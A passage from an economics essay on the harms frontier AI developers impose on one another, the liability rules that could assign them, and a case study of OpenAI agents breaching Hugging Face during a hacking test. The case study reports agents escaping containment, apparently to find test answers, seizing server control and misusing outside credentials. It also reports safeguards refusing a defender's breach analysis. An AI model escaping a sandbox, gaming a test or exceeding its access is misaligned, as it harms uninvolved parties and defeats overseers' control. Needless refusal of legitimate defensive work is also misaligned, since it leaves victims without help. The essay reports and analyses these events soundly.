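# Risks that frontier AI developers impose on one another, and who should be liable for them

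## What risks do AI developers impose on one another, and what is a liability rule?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable artificial intelligence models. Most discussion of the risks concerns harm to the public, but developers can also harm one another. One company's system may break into another's computers, an accident at one company may lead to new regulation of the whole industry, and a company that rushes may push its competitors to rush too.

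Economists have a theory of costs that fall on bystanders, and lawyers have rules for deciding who pays them. Both bear on whether it matters which developer the law makes pay, which is a harder question than it looks. Answering it requires a few terms, most of which come from economists who were thinking about factories, canals and gasworks.

### Smoke

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on someone who did not agree to it and who neither pays nor receives anything for it. The usual example is factory smoke, which the British economist Arthur Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare*, called a "heavy uncharged loss on the community" because it damaged buildings, spoiled vegetables, and made people use more lamplight and do more laundry. In his notes, Pigou cited a 1918 study in which the Manchester Air Pollution Advisory Board compared the weekly wash in 100 working-class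 homes in smoky Manchester with the wash in 100 homes in clean Harrogate. The Manchester households spent 7½ old pence a week more on fuel and washing materials, which came to more than £290,000 a year over the whole city, not counting labour.

The factory owners paid none of this, so they had no reason to consider it when deciding how much coal to burn. They looked only at what Pigou called the private net product of their investment, which is what it yielded to them. The social net product is what it yields to everybody, minus the damage. When the private net product is higher than the social net product, self-interest leads to too much smoke, and Pigou thought the state could correct this with a tax. Coase (1960) observed in *The Problem of Social Cost* that most economists after Pigou had concluded that the law should make the factory owner liable for the damage, a conclusion he went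 on to dispute.

Public harm is loss that falls on people and organisations other than AI developers, such as a patient who gets bad advice or a bank whose accounts a criminal empties with a model's help. A cross-developer externality is one that a developer's conduct imposes on other AI developers. Pigou drew a similar line, separating producers of the same commodity from everyone else and discussing them in a separate chapter. The distinction matters here because frontier developers are few and know each other, so they could conceivably bargain over the harm they do one another, while the billions of people who make up the public could not.

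The *International AI Safety Report* is the nearest thing to an official account of the problem. Governments initiated it at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and independent experts write it with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The 2026 edition lists market failure among four kinds of obstacle to managing AI risk (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). According to the report, many harms fall on third parties, and companies have less reason to invest in prevention when a harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. For example, when a system helps someone make intimate images of people without their consent, the victims suffer psychological and social harm that is not counted in the cost of developing the product. As with Pigou's smoke, this harm falls on the public. The report's account of market failure includes other developers mainly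 as competitors, who may take market share from a cautious company.

### How one developer's conduct reaches another

The most obvious risk is direct damage to another company's systems. In *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* (July 2026), Rachel Metz reported that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

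A catastrophe caused by one AI developer would harm them all. If a model helped somebody start a pandemic, or escaped its developer's control and crippled the power grid, the careful developers would lose customers, staff and data centres along with the careless one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race with this shared danger, in which each developer gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed adds. In a hypothetical industry of three developers worth $100 billion each, one speeds up and adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would wipe out all three. Its own expected loss (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability) rises by $1 billion, and the combined expected loss of the other two rises by $2 billion. If it considers only its own interest, it ignores two-thirds of the added expected loss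 to the industry and all of the damage to the public, which would be far larger.

Developers also share a reputation. One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which polled 272 specialists, expected companies to want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island" because of the public and regulatory backlash. After the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the whole American nuclear industry faced tighter rules, including operators who had done nothing wrong.

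Something similar may have begun after the Hugging Face breach. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in it, two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) explains that developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The bill would apply to any company whose system cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year, with penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The breach may only have hastened the bill, since two days is very little time to draft one. The bill was still in committee in late November 2026. Even so, it would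 cover companies based on their size, regardless of their safety record. In September, three state lawmakers responded to the same breach by asking the leading AI companies, not just OpenAI, for an industry-wide safety pact, as KTVU reported in *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

Capabilities can also leak, or a competitor can copy them. The common way to copy them is distillation, training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. China has rejected such claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation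 attacks* (2026).

A developer whose model is copied loses part of the return on its research. It is also exposed to the risks of one more powerful model in the world, and Anthropic argues that such copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as those against helping with biological weapons. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, though the argument does not depend on that interest. Copiers may now be harvesting less data from the models. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, October 2026) puts the fall at around 90 to 99%, on early evidence. But copiers also buy logs of other people's legitimate conversations with the models, which is much harder for a developer to stop.

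The risk that has worried people in the industry longest is that one developer's haste will push others to rush. Suppose a developer plans six months of safety testing, and a competitor with a similar model skips its own tests and releases in March. The first developer can finish testing and lose customers, or cut the tests short and take on more risk. Either way, the competitor has made it worse off without interfering with its systems. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", a line quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, analysed this pressure in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They acknowledged that their argument depends on there being a real advantage in being first. In many markets the latecomer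 does better because it can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and where that holds, the pressure to cut safety work weakens. They were analysing the pessimistic case, not forecasting it. The pressure helps explain why AI companies sometimes ask for regulation, since, as a columnist in The National pointed out in September 2026, common rules protect each company from being the only one disadvantaged by restraint.

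### Destroyed resources and lost customers

Some of these losses are real externalities, which use up or destroy something of value, such as weeks of engineers' time at Hugging Face, a data centre or a life. Others are pecuniary externalities, which work only through the market, by changing prices or moving customers from one seller to another. A seller who loses customers may suffer just as badly, but someone else gains what that seller loses, so it is not a loss to society as a whole.

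Pigou made the argument about railways and canals. Some writers of the time held that the costs of a new railway should include the canal owners' lost earnings, which would have been a reason to make railways compensate canals. Pigou called this a fallacy. Suppose a canal owner charges £10 to carry a load and spends £6 carrying it, making £4. In a competitive market, the railway takes the load only if it can carry it for less than £6, because the canal owner would drop the price to £6 rather than lose the business. The canal owner then loses £4, and the merchant who ships the load gains at least £4. There is no overall loss, and a rule that made the railway pay would only have kept the worse technology in use.

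On this reasoning, if one developer releases a better model and another's subscribers leave for it, there is no social loss to compensate. Copying is harder to classify because only some of the harm is pecuniary. US officials have estimated that it costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, according to a single anonymous source in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Part of that loss comes from customers switching to something cheaper, which is pecuniary. But Pigou noticed that when an inventor can neither patent an improvement nor keep it secret, the public soon receives the reward through lower prices, and the inventor earns less from the work than it is worth to everyone else. If copying leads developers to do less research, that is a real loss, as is the danger from missing safeguards, and the profit estimate measures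 neither.

A race for market leadership contains both kinds of externality, and the pecuniary kind can lead to the real kind. Suppose that whichever of two developers releases first will win contracts worth $1 billion in profit. The prize itself is only a transfer, because one developer wins the contracts at the other's expense. But each may drop two months of testing to win, and the extra chance of an accident is a real externality for the other developer and the public. Gan's model represents the two separately, as a contest for the lead and a hazard externality. Pigou made nearly the same point in a footnote on new weapons, which take labour to make but leave no country better off if its rivals have them too.

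The law mostly compensates real losses. A company can usually sue for repairs if a careless neighbour wrecks its servers, but it generally has no claim if it loses customers to a better product. The British Board of Trade applied the same principle in 1910, when it waived the requirement for Ardrossan's town corporation to consent to a new electric lighting scheme, because it did not consider competition with a gasworks a good enough objection. If the law did otherwise, anyone who improved a product would owe compensation to every competitor they outdid. The law makes exceptions when a company takes customers by unfair means. Pigou mentions European laws against false claims and against passing off one's goods as those of a well-known firm.

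### What the three liability rules make a developer weigh

A liability rule decides who must pay for a harm and under what conditions. Askell and colleagues write that liability, market forces and regulation usually give companies a reason to make safe products. Market forces work through customers, who can refuse to buy something dangerous, but this does little to protect bystanders. Faulty brakes, such as those that may have affected more than 8,000 Volkswagens recalled in 2018, endanger pedestrians who never chose the car. A developer is in the same position if a competitor's system breaks into its network.

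Under a rule of no liability, the victim bears the loss. Under negligence, the party that caused the harm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Economists usually take that to mean it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented. Under strict liability, the party that caused the harm pays however careful it was.

Suppose a developer plans a project with a 10% chance of doing $100 million of damage to another developer's systems. A safety test costing $4 million would cut the chance to 4%. The expected damage is $10 million without the test and $4 million with it, so the test is worth running because it reduces expected damage by $6 million and costs only $4 million.

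| Rule | Developer's expected cost without the test | Developer's expected cost with the test | What the developer does | Expected loss left with the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $4m | Skips the test | $10m |
| Negligence | $10m | $4m | Runs the test | $4m |
| Strict liability | $10m | $8m | Runs the test | $0 |

With no liability, the developer has no financial reason to pay for the test. Under either negligence or strict liability it runs the test, but only strict liability makes it pay for the $4 million of expected damage that remains. That difference can decide whether the project goes ahead. Suppose the project would earn $7 million before these costs. Under negligence, the developer goes ahead because it pays only the $4 million for the test, although the full cost to everyone is $8 million. Under strict liability, it would have to pay the whole $8 million,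 so it drops the project.

All this assumes that a court can tell who caused the harm. Bengio and colleagues doubt that existing law can be relied on here, because harms from AI are hard to trace to particular design choices and because model developers, application builders, deployers and users all share responsibility. In the example, if victims can trace the harm only half the time, strict liability costs the developer $5 million without the test and $6 million with it, so the developer skips the test. Negligence still makes testing the less expensive choice, at $4 million with the test and $5 million without it, provided the court can also find out that the developer skipped the test.

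How much liability a company can bear depends on its rent, which in economics means what it earns above the minimum it needs to stay in its line of business. Suppose a developer makes a profit of $130 million a year, but its owners would keep it going for as little as $100 million. Its rent is $30 million a year. It could stay in business with a liability bill of $20 million a year, but a bill of $40 million a year would eventually drive it out.

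## If developers could bargain freely, would it matter who is liable?

If bargaining cost nothing, developers would act the same way whichever of them had to pay for the harm they do one another. Liability would still greatly affect each developer's finances, and the public might be no safer. The economist Ronald Coase made this argument in *The Problem of Social Cost*, and most other economists did not believe it at first. He defended an early version at a dinner in Chicago with about twenty economists, including Milton Friedman. All of them disagreed with him at the start of the evening and agreed with him by the end, according to George Stigler's recollection, which Galiani retells in *AI at Your Side*.

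### Cattle and crops

Coase argued that protecting one neighbour usually means harming the other, and he objected that economists after Pigou had asked only how to restrain the factory. In an English case of 1879, a London doctor had built a consulting room against a confectioner's kitchen and found that he could not listen to his patients' chests over the noise of the machinery. The confectioner had been using one of his two mortars in the same spot for more than 60 years. Either the doctor would lose the use of his room or the confectioner would lose the use of his mortars, and Coase thought the economic question was which loss was worse.

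His main example is a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a farmer's land. Adding a third steer to the herd raises the crop damage from $3 a year to $6. If the cattle-raiser is liable, keeping that steer adds $3 to what he owes the farmer. If he is not liable, the farmer will pay him up to $3 to get rid of it, and he gives up that money by keeping it. Either way the third steer costs him $3, and he keeps it only if it is worth more than that to him. The law still has to settle who holds the right to begin with, because otherwise neither man knows who should pay whom.

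Bargaining may also lead the farmer to change what he does. Suppose a field yields a crop worth $12 and costs $10 to cultivate, and the cattle destroy $3 of the crop. A liable cattle-raiser would rather pay the farmer $2.50 to leave the field empty than pay $3 in damages, and the farmer would rather have the $2.50 than the $2 he makes by farming. The field goes out of use, which is the right result because, after the damage, it was producing only $9 of crops at a cost of $10.

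### Two developers

The neighbours could instead be two AI developers, A and B. A gains $60 million by rushing a model through testing, which causes B $100 million in real damage, such as wrecked servers. That figure excludes lost customers.

If A is liable, rushing would earn it 60 and cost it 100 in damages, so it slows down. If A is not liable, B can offer it a side payment, which is money or resources given in return for a change in conduct. A will accept anything over 60 and B will pay anything under 100. If they settle on 80, A slows down in this case too.

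| Who is liable | What happens | A's result | B's result | Joint result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is liable | A slows down | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A is not liable, and they do not bargain | A rushes | +60 | −100 | −40 |
| A is not liable, and B pays A 80 | A slows down | +80 | −80 | 0 |

The bargain is worth 40 to the two of them together, because they give up a gain of 60 to avoid a loss of 100. A single company that owned both A and B would do the same without any bargain.

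Coase's reasoning can also favour rushing. Suppose rushing is worth 150 to A instead of 60. If A is liable, it rushes, pays B 100 and keeps 50. If A is not liable, it rushes and keeps all 150, because B would pay at most 100 to stop it. So A rushes under either rule, and the two companies together are 50 better off than if A had slowed down.

### What stays the same and what changes

The Coase theorem, named by Stigler, makes two claims, which Medema and Zerbe's *The Coase Theorem* (1998) calls the efficiency hypothesis and the invariance hypothesis. The efficiency hypothesis is that free bargaining leads to an efficient outcome whoever holds the right at the start, meaning that no further deal could make one party better off without making another worse off. For companies that care only about money, this is the outcome that gives them the most money in total. The invariance hypothesis adds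 that the parties reach the same outcome under every liability rule. The weak version of the theorem includes only the efficiency hypothesis, while the strong version includes both.

Under both hypotheses, each party's wealth can still depend on who is liable. A slows down in either case, but it ends up with nothing if it is liable and with 80 if it is not. A developer could therefore lobby hard over liability even if it expected the law not to affect how fast anyone worked.

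Of the two claims, invariance is easier to refute. A man living next to a nightclub might pay at most $500 a year for quiet, because that is all he can spare, but refuse to sell a legal right to quiet for less than $5,000. Suppose the noise is worth $2,000 a year to the club. If the man holds the right, the club won't pay his price and the street stays quiet. The street stays noisy if the club holds the right, because the man can't afford to buy it. Both outcomes are efficient, since neither leaves room for a further deal, but they differ. Gaps of this size are realistic. Medema and Zerbe report that people asked to price environmental goods repeatedly demanded two to nineteen times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it.

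This should be less of a problem between companies, because in theory a company values a right at the money it brings in, whether it is buying or selling. But a company must earn enough to pay the damages or the side payment, so its rents matter.

### When a deal costs more than it saves

So far A and B have reached agreement for free. In practice they would have to hire lawyers, agree on what counts as rushing, write it down, and check each other's testing. The costs of finding, negotiating, checking and enforcing a bargain are called transaction costs. Coase thought they were often high enough to prevent deals that would otherwise go ahead.

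In the earlier case, where rushing is worth 60 to A, the outcome depends on the liability rule if reaching and enforcing a deal costs 50. If A is liable, it still slows down to avoid paying 100 in damages, and it needs no deal to do so. If A is not liable, a deal would save the two companies 40 but cost them 50, so they do not make one. A rushes and B loses 100, which leaves the two companies together 40 worse off than if A had slowed down.

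Coase's point that harm runs both ways is a reason not to always make the party doing the damage pay. Suppose B can spend 30 on better security, which would cut its loss from 100 to 20. The harm now costs B 50 in total, and rushing is worth 60 to A, so the two are 10 better off together if A rushes and B protects itself than if A slows down. If they can bargain freely, they will reach this outcome whether or not A is liable. If A is liable, it pays for the security and the remaining damage. If A is not liable, B pays for the security, because it would offer at most 50 for A to slow down and A would want at least 60.

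With bargaining costs of 50, they get there only if A is *not* liable. If A has to compensate B for whatever damage occurs, B has no reason to spend 30 preventing it. A faces the full bill of 100 and slows down, and the two companies miss out on the 10. (A court could fix this by reducing the damages of a victim that failed to protect itself, but it would have to know what the security cost and how well it worked.)

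Wentworth (2023), in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, argues that liability should usually fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. If sparks from a steam train set fire to a farmer's crops, and the cheapest remedy is for the farmer to plant clover, then perhaps the farmer should bear the loss. Wentworth's main concern is harm from people misusing AI products, for which he would hold the company liable because millions of users will never all be careful. Between two developers, it is much less obvious whether A's testing or B's security would be the cheaper precaution, and a court may find it hard to tell.

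How much the theorem proves depends on what counts as a transaction cost. Coase listed the costs of finding the other party, negotiating, drawing up a contract and inspecting the results. Some later economists widened the term to include every effect of imperfect information, such as bluffing about what a deal is worth. Under that definition, bargaining without transaction costs can never fail, because any failure would itself count as a transaction cost. Medema and Zerbe concede that this may make the theorem a tautology. The economist Robert Cooter argued that one could make an equally good case for the opposite theorem, that two parties who can bargain at no cost never agree on how to share the gains. He thought the truth lay in between, with people reaching a deal more often than not.

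Coase did not think costless bargaining described any real economy. He wrote in 1988, in a passage Galiani quotes, that the world without transaction costs was one "which I was hoping to persuade economists to leave".

### People outside the bargain

In the earlier case, rushing is worth 150 to A and costs B 100. If it also does 300 of harm to the public, the net result is a loss of 250. A and B still prefer the fast release, because together they gain 50 and bear none of the public harm. Changing which of them is liable to the other does not affect this.

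If the public could bargain as easily as the developers, it would stop A. B would contribute up to 100 to slow A down, so the public would have to add only a little over 50 to save itself 300. But if the $300 million of harm falls on 100 million people, each loses $3, which is too little for anyone to hire a lawyer or join a negotiation. Coase accepted that bargaining works badly in such cases. He thought government regulation was especially likely to improve matters when many people are affected, as is normally the case with smoke, but he warned that regulation has its own costs and that doing nothing is sometimes better.

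Bargaining between developers can even make the public worse off. In the example where B can buy better security for 30, suppose A is liable to B. If they cannot bargain, A slows down, which also keeps the public safe. If they can bargain for free, A pays for B's security, covers the remaining damage and rushes ahead. The two developers share a gain of 10, while the public loses 300. When developers can more easily settle the harm they do one another, that harm restrains them less, and the public may lose protection it relied on.

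A private bargain can also help outsiders. In the original example, B pays A 80 to slow down, and the public benefits from the extra testing without paying anything. The effect on outsiders depends on whether the bargain slows the developers down or speeds them up, and the developers have no reason of their own to take that effect into account.

### When every developer is both injurer and victim

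In the examples so far, A harms B, but in a race each developer both causes harm and suffers it. Suppose each of three developers gains 60 by rushing and imposes a loss of 40 on each of the other two. Each developer's result then depends on whether the others rush.

| How many of the other two rush | Its result if it slows down | Its result if it rushes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +60 |
| One | −40 | +20 |
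| Both | −80 | −20 |

A developer gains 60 by rushing, whatever the others do, so all three rush. Each then loses 80 from the others' speed, for a net loss of 20. If all three had slowed down, each would have ended up with 0. This is a three-player prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does what is best for itself and all end up worse off.

Full liability stops the rush. A developer that rushes gains 60 and owes 40 to each of the other two, so it loses 20, while one that slows down comes out at 0 because the others compensate it for any harm they do. If all three rushed anyway, liability would not make any of them richer or poorer, since each would pay out 80, receive 80, and still be 20 down. But liability protects a developer that slows down alone, which would otherwise lose 80 to the two that kept rushing.

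A joint agreement to slow down also works, and because the three developers are identical, none has to pay another. But all three have to join. If two slowed down while the third kept rushing, each of the two would lose 40, compared with 20 if there were no agreement. Two developers can settle a harm that runs only between them, but here any one of the three can prevent a deal by refusing to join.

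Galiani raises the further difficulty that even costless bargaining can fail with three or more parties. Whatever two of them agree to pay the third, the third can offer one of them a better private deal, and the agreement collapses. Aivazian and Callen published this result in 1981. Medema and Zerbe consider it mistaken and cite a reply by Coase from the same year, so economists disagree about how serious the problem is. It does not arise with these numbers, as long as the agreement lapses when anyone leaves. If two developers left to rush together, the third would rush too, and each would be back to losing 20. If those who remained kept their promises regardless, two developers leaving together would each gain 20, and one leaving alone would gain 60. The agreement therefore needs a way to deal with a developer that free-rides on the others' restraint.

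Sometimes the developers themselves do better overall if one of them rushes. Suppose one of the three has a better use for speed and gains 90 from it. That is more than the 80 it costs the other two, so the best joint result is for it to rush alone while the others slow down. Under full liability, it rushes, pays the others 80 in total and keeps 10. Without liability, the three can agree to the same arrangement, though the others may receive less, since any payment over 20 each leaves them better off than a race would. As with two developers, if they can bargain, the liability rule changes the payments but not their conduct.

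### What people do in the laboratory

Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer later tested Coase's idea with real people and small amounts of money, starting with *The Coase Theorem: Some Experimental Tests* (1982). Their subjects chose one outcome from a list, and each outcome paid the two sides different sums. One side, the controller, had the right to impose any outcome. In the simplified version that Medema and Zerbe describe, the controller can take $5 and leave the other side with nothing, or the two sides can take $4 each. The second option has the higher total, so the other side should be able to buy the controller's agreement by handing over more than $1 of its $4.

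Across well over 500 experiments of this kind, the parties chose the outcome with the highest total payoff 92% of the time (94% with full information and 90% without it). Hoffman and Spitzer tested large groups in *Experimental Tests of the Coase Theorem with Large Bargaining Groups* (1986), and these did slightly better, though most theorists would have expected them to do worse. Pooling several studies, Medema and Zerbe put the success rate at 98% for groups of 10 and 20 people combined, and at 100% for groups of 20 alone. When nineteen people faced a single controller, they picked representatives to negotiate for them.

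This is encouraging for an industry with only a handful of frontier developers, but agreement was easier in the experiments than it would be in a race, for at least two reasons. The subjects were students with only a few dollars at stake, so they had little to lose by being agreeable. More importantly, each group settled on a single outcome that applied to everyone. In a race, each developer sets its own speed and can sign an agreement but keep rushing, so even if a group of 20 can choose a common policy, its members might have trouble keeping to it.

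Most controllers split the money almost equally, even though that often left them with less than they could have taken without anyone's consent. One explanation was that they had won the position on a coin toss and did not feel entitled to it. When experimenters made subjects earn the position by winning a game, or explained more carefully what it allowed them to do, the controllers drove harder bargains, but about 90% of outcomes were still efficient. This fits the weak version of the theorem well.

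Those experiments were about sums of money. *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1990) compared money with things that people might want to keep. In the first experiment, 44 Cornell students traded tokens that the experimenters would redeem for cash, at a different value for each student. The experimenters then gave half the students, chosen at random, a coffee mug that sold for $6 in the university bookstore, and let the students trade the mugs. If owning a mug did not change how much a student valued it, about half the mugs should have changed hands. The tokens traded almost exactly as predicted, but the mugs traded at only a fifth of the predicted rate, and the typical owner wanted more than twice what the typical buyer would pay. Repeating the market four times did not close the gap.

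The same thing happened when people bargained in pairs, which is closer to what Coase had in mind. One member of each pair held a ticket worth $3 to its owner and $5 to the other member, and 29 of the 35 pairs agreed on a sale. The pairs then bargained over a bar of Swiss chocolate that one of them had won. Because the winner was chosen at random, the person who valued the bar less should have held it in about half the pairs. That would have led to about 17.5 sales, but only 7 bars were sold. The cost of bargaining cannot explain the difference, because the same people had just traded tickets under the same rules.

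These results count against the invariance claim but leave the efficiency claim largely intact. Kahneman and colleagues concluded that owners had come to value their mugs and chocolate more, so there were fewer good deals to make. They did not conclude that people were passing up good deals. They expected companies to behave similarly with rights acquired by luck or history, such as airport landing slots, and with divisions the companies would never consider buying if they did not already own them.

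A developer's spare computing time is probably more like a token, since the developer can easily put a price on it. Its lead over rivals may be more like a mug, especially if its leaders care about being first for its own sake. Suppose A would pay only 60 for the right to rush but would want 120 to give it up, about the ratio Kahneman and colleagues found for mugs. If A is liable for B's loss of 100, it slows down. If A is not liable, it refuses B's offer of up to 100 and rushes. In that case it would matter who was liable even if bargaining were free.

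## What happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when they left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. The break-in did real damage, and the two companies then had a chance to settle the matter between themselves. This is the closest real-life case so far to the bargain between A and B, but it is a poor guide to how close rivals would treat each other, because Hugging Face mainly hosts other people's models and does not compete with OpenAI to build the most capable ones.

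### The break-in and what it cost

The attack ran from 9 to 13 July, according to Hugging Face's reconstruction (Forlini, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, 2026), though Reuters dated the start to 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI employees began to notice signs of the escape over the following weekend, and on 21 July the company announced that the attackers were its own models. Hugging Face therefore did not know whom to ask for compensation for its losses until eight days after the attack ended.

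About 700 agents (copies of the models working through the task on their own) took part, according to a lawsuit covered in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Less than 13 hours after first gaining access, they had administrator-level control across several groups of Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. The agents reached some internal datasets and several of its services' credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets.

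Hugging Face rebuilt machines, replaced credentials, had staff working around the clock, and advised its users to replace their own access keys. When its security team tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, the models refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker preparing one. Safeguards meant to protect the public therefore made it harder for Hugging Face to respond to the breach by OpenAI's agents. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it ran on its own machines.

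The attack also burdened OpenAI, which wrote that it was imposing strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity" (OpenAI, 2026). It shut down the unreleased prototype involved in the attack, brought in the security company CrowdStrike, and arranged for two research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved. Neither company's disclosure gives a dollar figure for any of this.

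The agents also did damage outside the two companies. They used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other online services, and misused a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs was running.

The economist Alex Tabarrok wrote that when a lab's test imposes costs on third parties, "that is a classic externality" (quoted in Zick 2026, *When AI Becomes The Hacker*). The description fits because Hugging Face never agreed to take part in the test, and its losses came directly from the break-in rather than from changes in market prices.

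### The claims Hugging Face could have brought

The main federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, under which victims can sue and prosecutors can bring charges. A claim under it would be weakest on intent because, as Zick, a lawyer at the firm Foley Hoag, points out, no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. On the day OpenAI came forward, Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's lawyers would surely have quoted this remark against Hugging Face, but it would not have defeated a claim, because a person can break into a computer on purpose without malice.

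British law has a similar gap. One offence under the UK's Computer Misuse Act covers "causing an act to be done", and the law firm HSF Kramer thinks that wording might apply to somebody who sets an agent to work. A prosecutor would still have to find a person with the required knowledge, intention or recklessness.

Negligence doesn't require intent, and Zick considers it the better fit. OpenAI chose to switch off the safety filters that normally stop its models from hacking, then ran the models in an environment that failed to contain them. Hugging Face would have had to show that a reasonably careful developer would have done more. OpenAI could reply that nobody had seen an attack like this before, and Delangue had again helped it by calling the attack an "unprecedented event". Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that some security researchers saw something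 more ordinary, a badly configured test environment. Human error of that kind is much easier to call negligent.

According to the lawsuit, OpenAI took a compromised part of its test set-up offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July, two days before the attack began. If its staff understood by then how that part had been compromised, OpenAI would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the danger.

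OpenAI could also have pointed to Hugging Face's own security. The agents had spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. Afterwards Hugging Face closed the weakness that had let them in and changed its alarms so that a serious alert reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this had not always happened. Coase argued that both parties contribute to a harm, and a court might have reduced the damages for that reason. But only OpenAI could have known that the test was running. Hugging Face needed good defences against human hackers anyway, and it is hard to see what more it could sensibly have spent on guarding against an experiment it had never heard of. OpenAI looks like the party that could have prevented the harm more cheaply, which makes it the better candidate to pay. Even then, American courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial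 loss, so Hugging Face might have had to bear part of the loss itself.

California's computer crime law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone else to access it. A second California law, in force since 1 January 2026, seems especially relevant because it bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing as a defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

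That rule removes a defence, but Hugging Face would apparently still have had to prove that OpenAI *knowingly* caused the access. It could have argued that managers had deliberately avoided finding out what their agents might do, or tried to attribute the agents' own "knowledge" to the company, much as courts make employers answer for what employees do at work. There is some evidence of such knowledge, since METR's report, as cited in the lawsuit, found that some agents' reasoning had treated the attack as "out of scope and unethical". But no court has decided whether an agent counts as an employee for this purpose, and HSF Kramer describes the question as untested in Britain as well.

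In *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), Clyde & Co expected legal responsibility to stay with the organisations that develop, deploy or control AI systems, but thought it too early to tell whether anyone had broken the law. That seems a fair summary of Hugging Face's position in late July. It had a decent case, especially in negligence, but could not be certain of winning.

### A request for $100 million of computing power

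Hugging Face did not sue. Delangue flew to San Francisco to meet OpenAI's executives and then published his requests, according to Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for ‘radical transparency’*. He asked OpenAI to release the agents' traces, the step-by-step records of what they had done, so that any researcher could study them. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing power, which the Hugging Face community would use to build defences against cyberattacks.

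OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. Around the same time, the chipmaker Nvidia launched an alliance to work on AI security with both open and closed models. Hugging Face joined the alliance, but OpenAI did not.

The request for records was partly met. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and METR's independent report came out the same day. The reports described what the agents had done but did not give researchers the full traces. The request for computing power seems not to have led to an agreement, as neither company appears to have announced one by early December.

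Hugging Face did get help with the investigation and a place in OpenAI's trusted access programme, which lets approved defenders use its models for security work that the models would otherwise refuse. This access dealt with the problem its team had met during the attack. In OpenAI's announcement, Delangue said he was grateful for the collaboration. This could be read as a small informal settlement in which OpenAI gave practical help and received goodwill, but the companies published no terms, and OpenAI may well have offered the help anyway.

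On 3 September, Nvidia confirmed that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (Tech.eu, *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face*, 2026). The price consists of $11.9 billion plus about $1 billion in shares meant to keep staff from leaving, and the deal needs regulators' approval (Hale, *'The planets aligned'*, 2026). In October, the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control over a key channel for distributing AI (Stan, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left the company in November, but the sale still seemed on course to close in the first half of 2027 (Lee, *With Jensen Huang Gone, Hugging Face’s CEO Is Doubling Down*).

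Nvidia has also invested in OpenAI. Once the sale closes, Nvidia will own Hugging Face and part of OpenAI, so any money it won from OpenAI would come partly out of its own investment. This gives Nvidia less reason to sue than an independent Hugging Face had. It could explain why Hugging Face held back in July only if talks about a sale had already begun by then.

### A suit from outside

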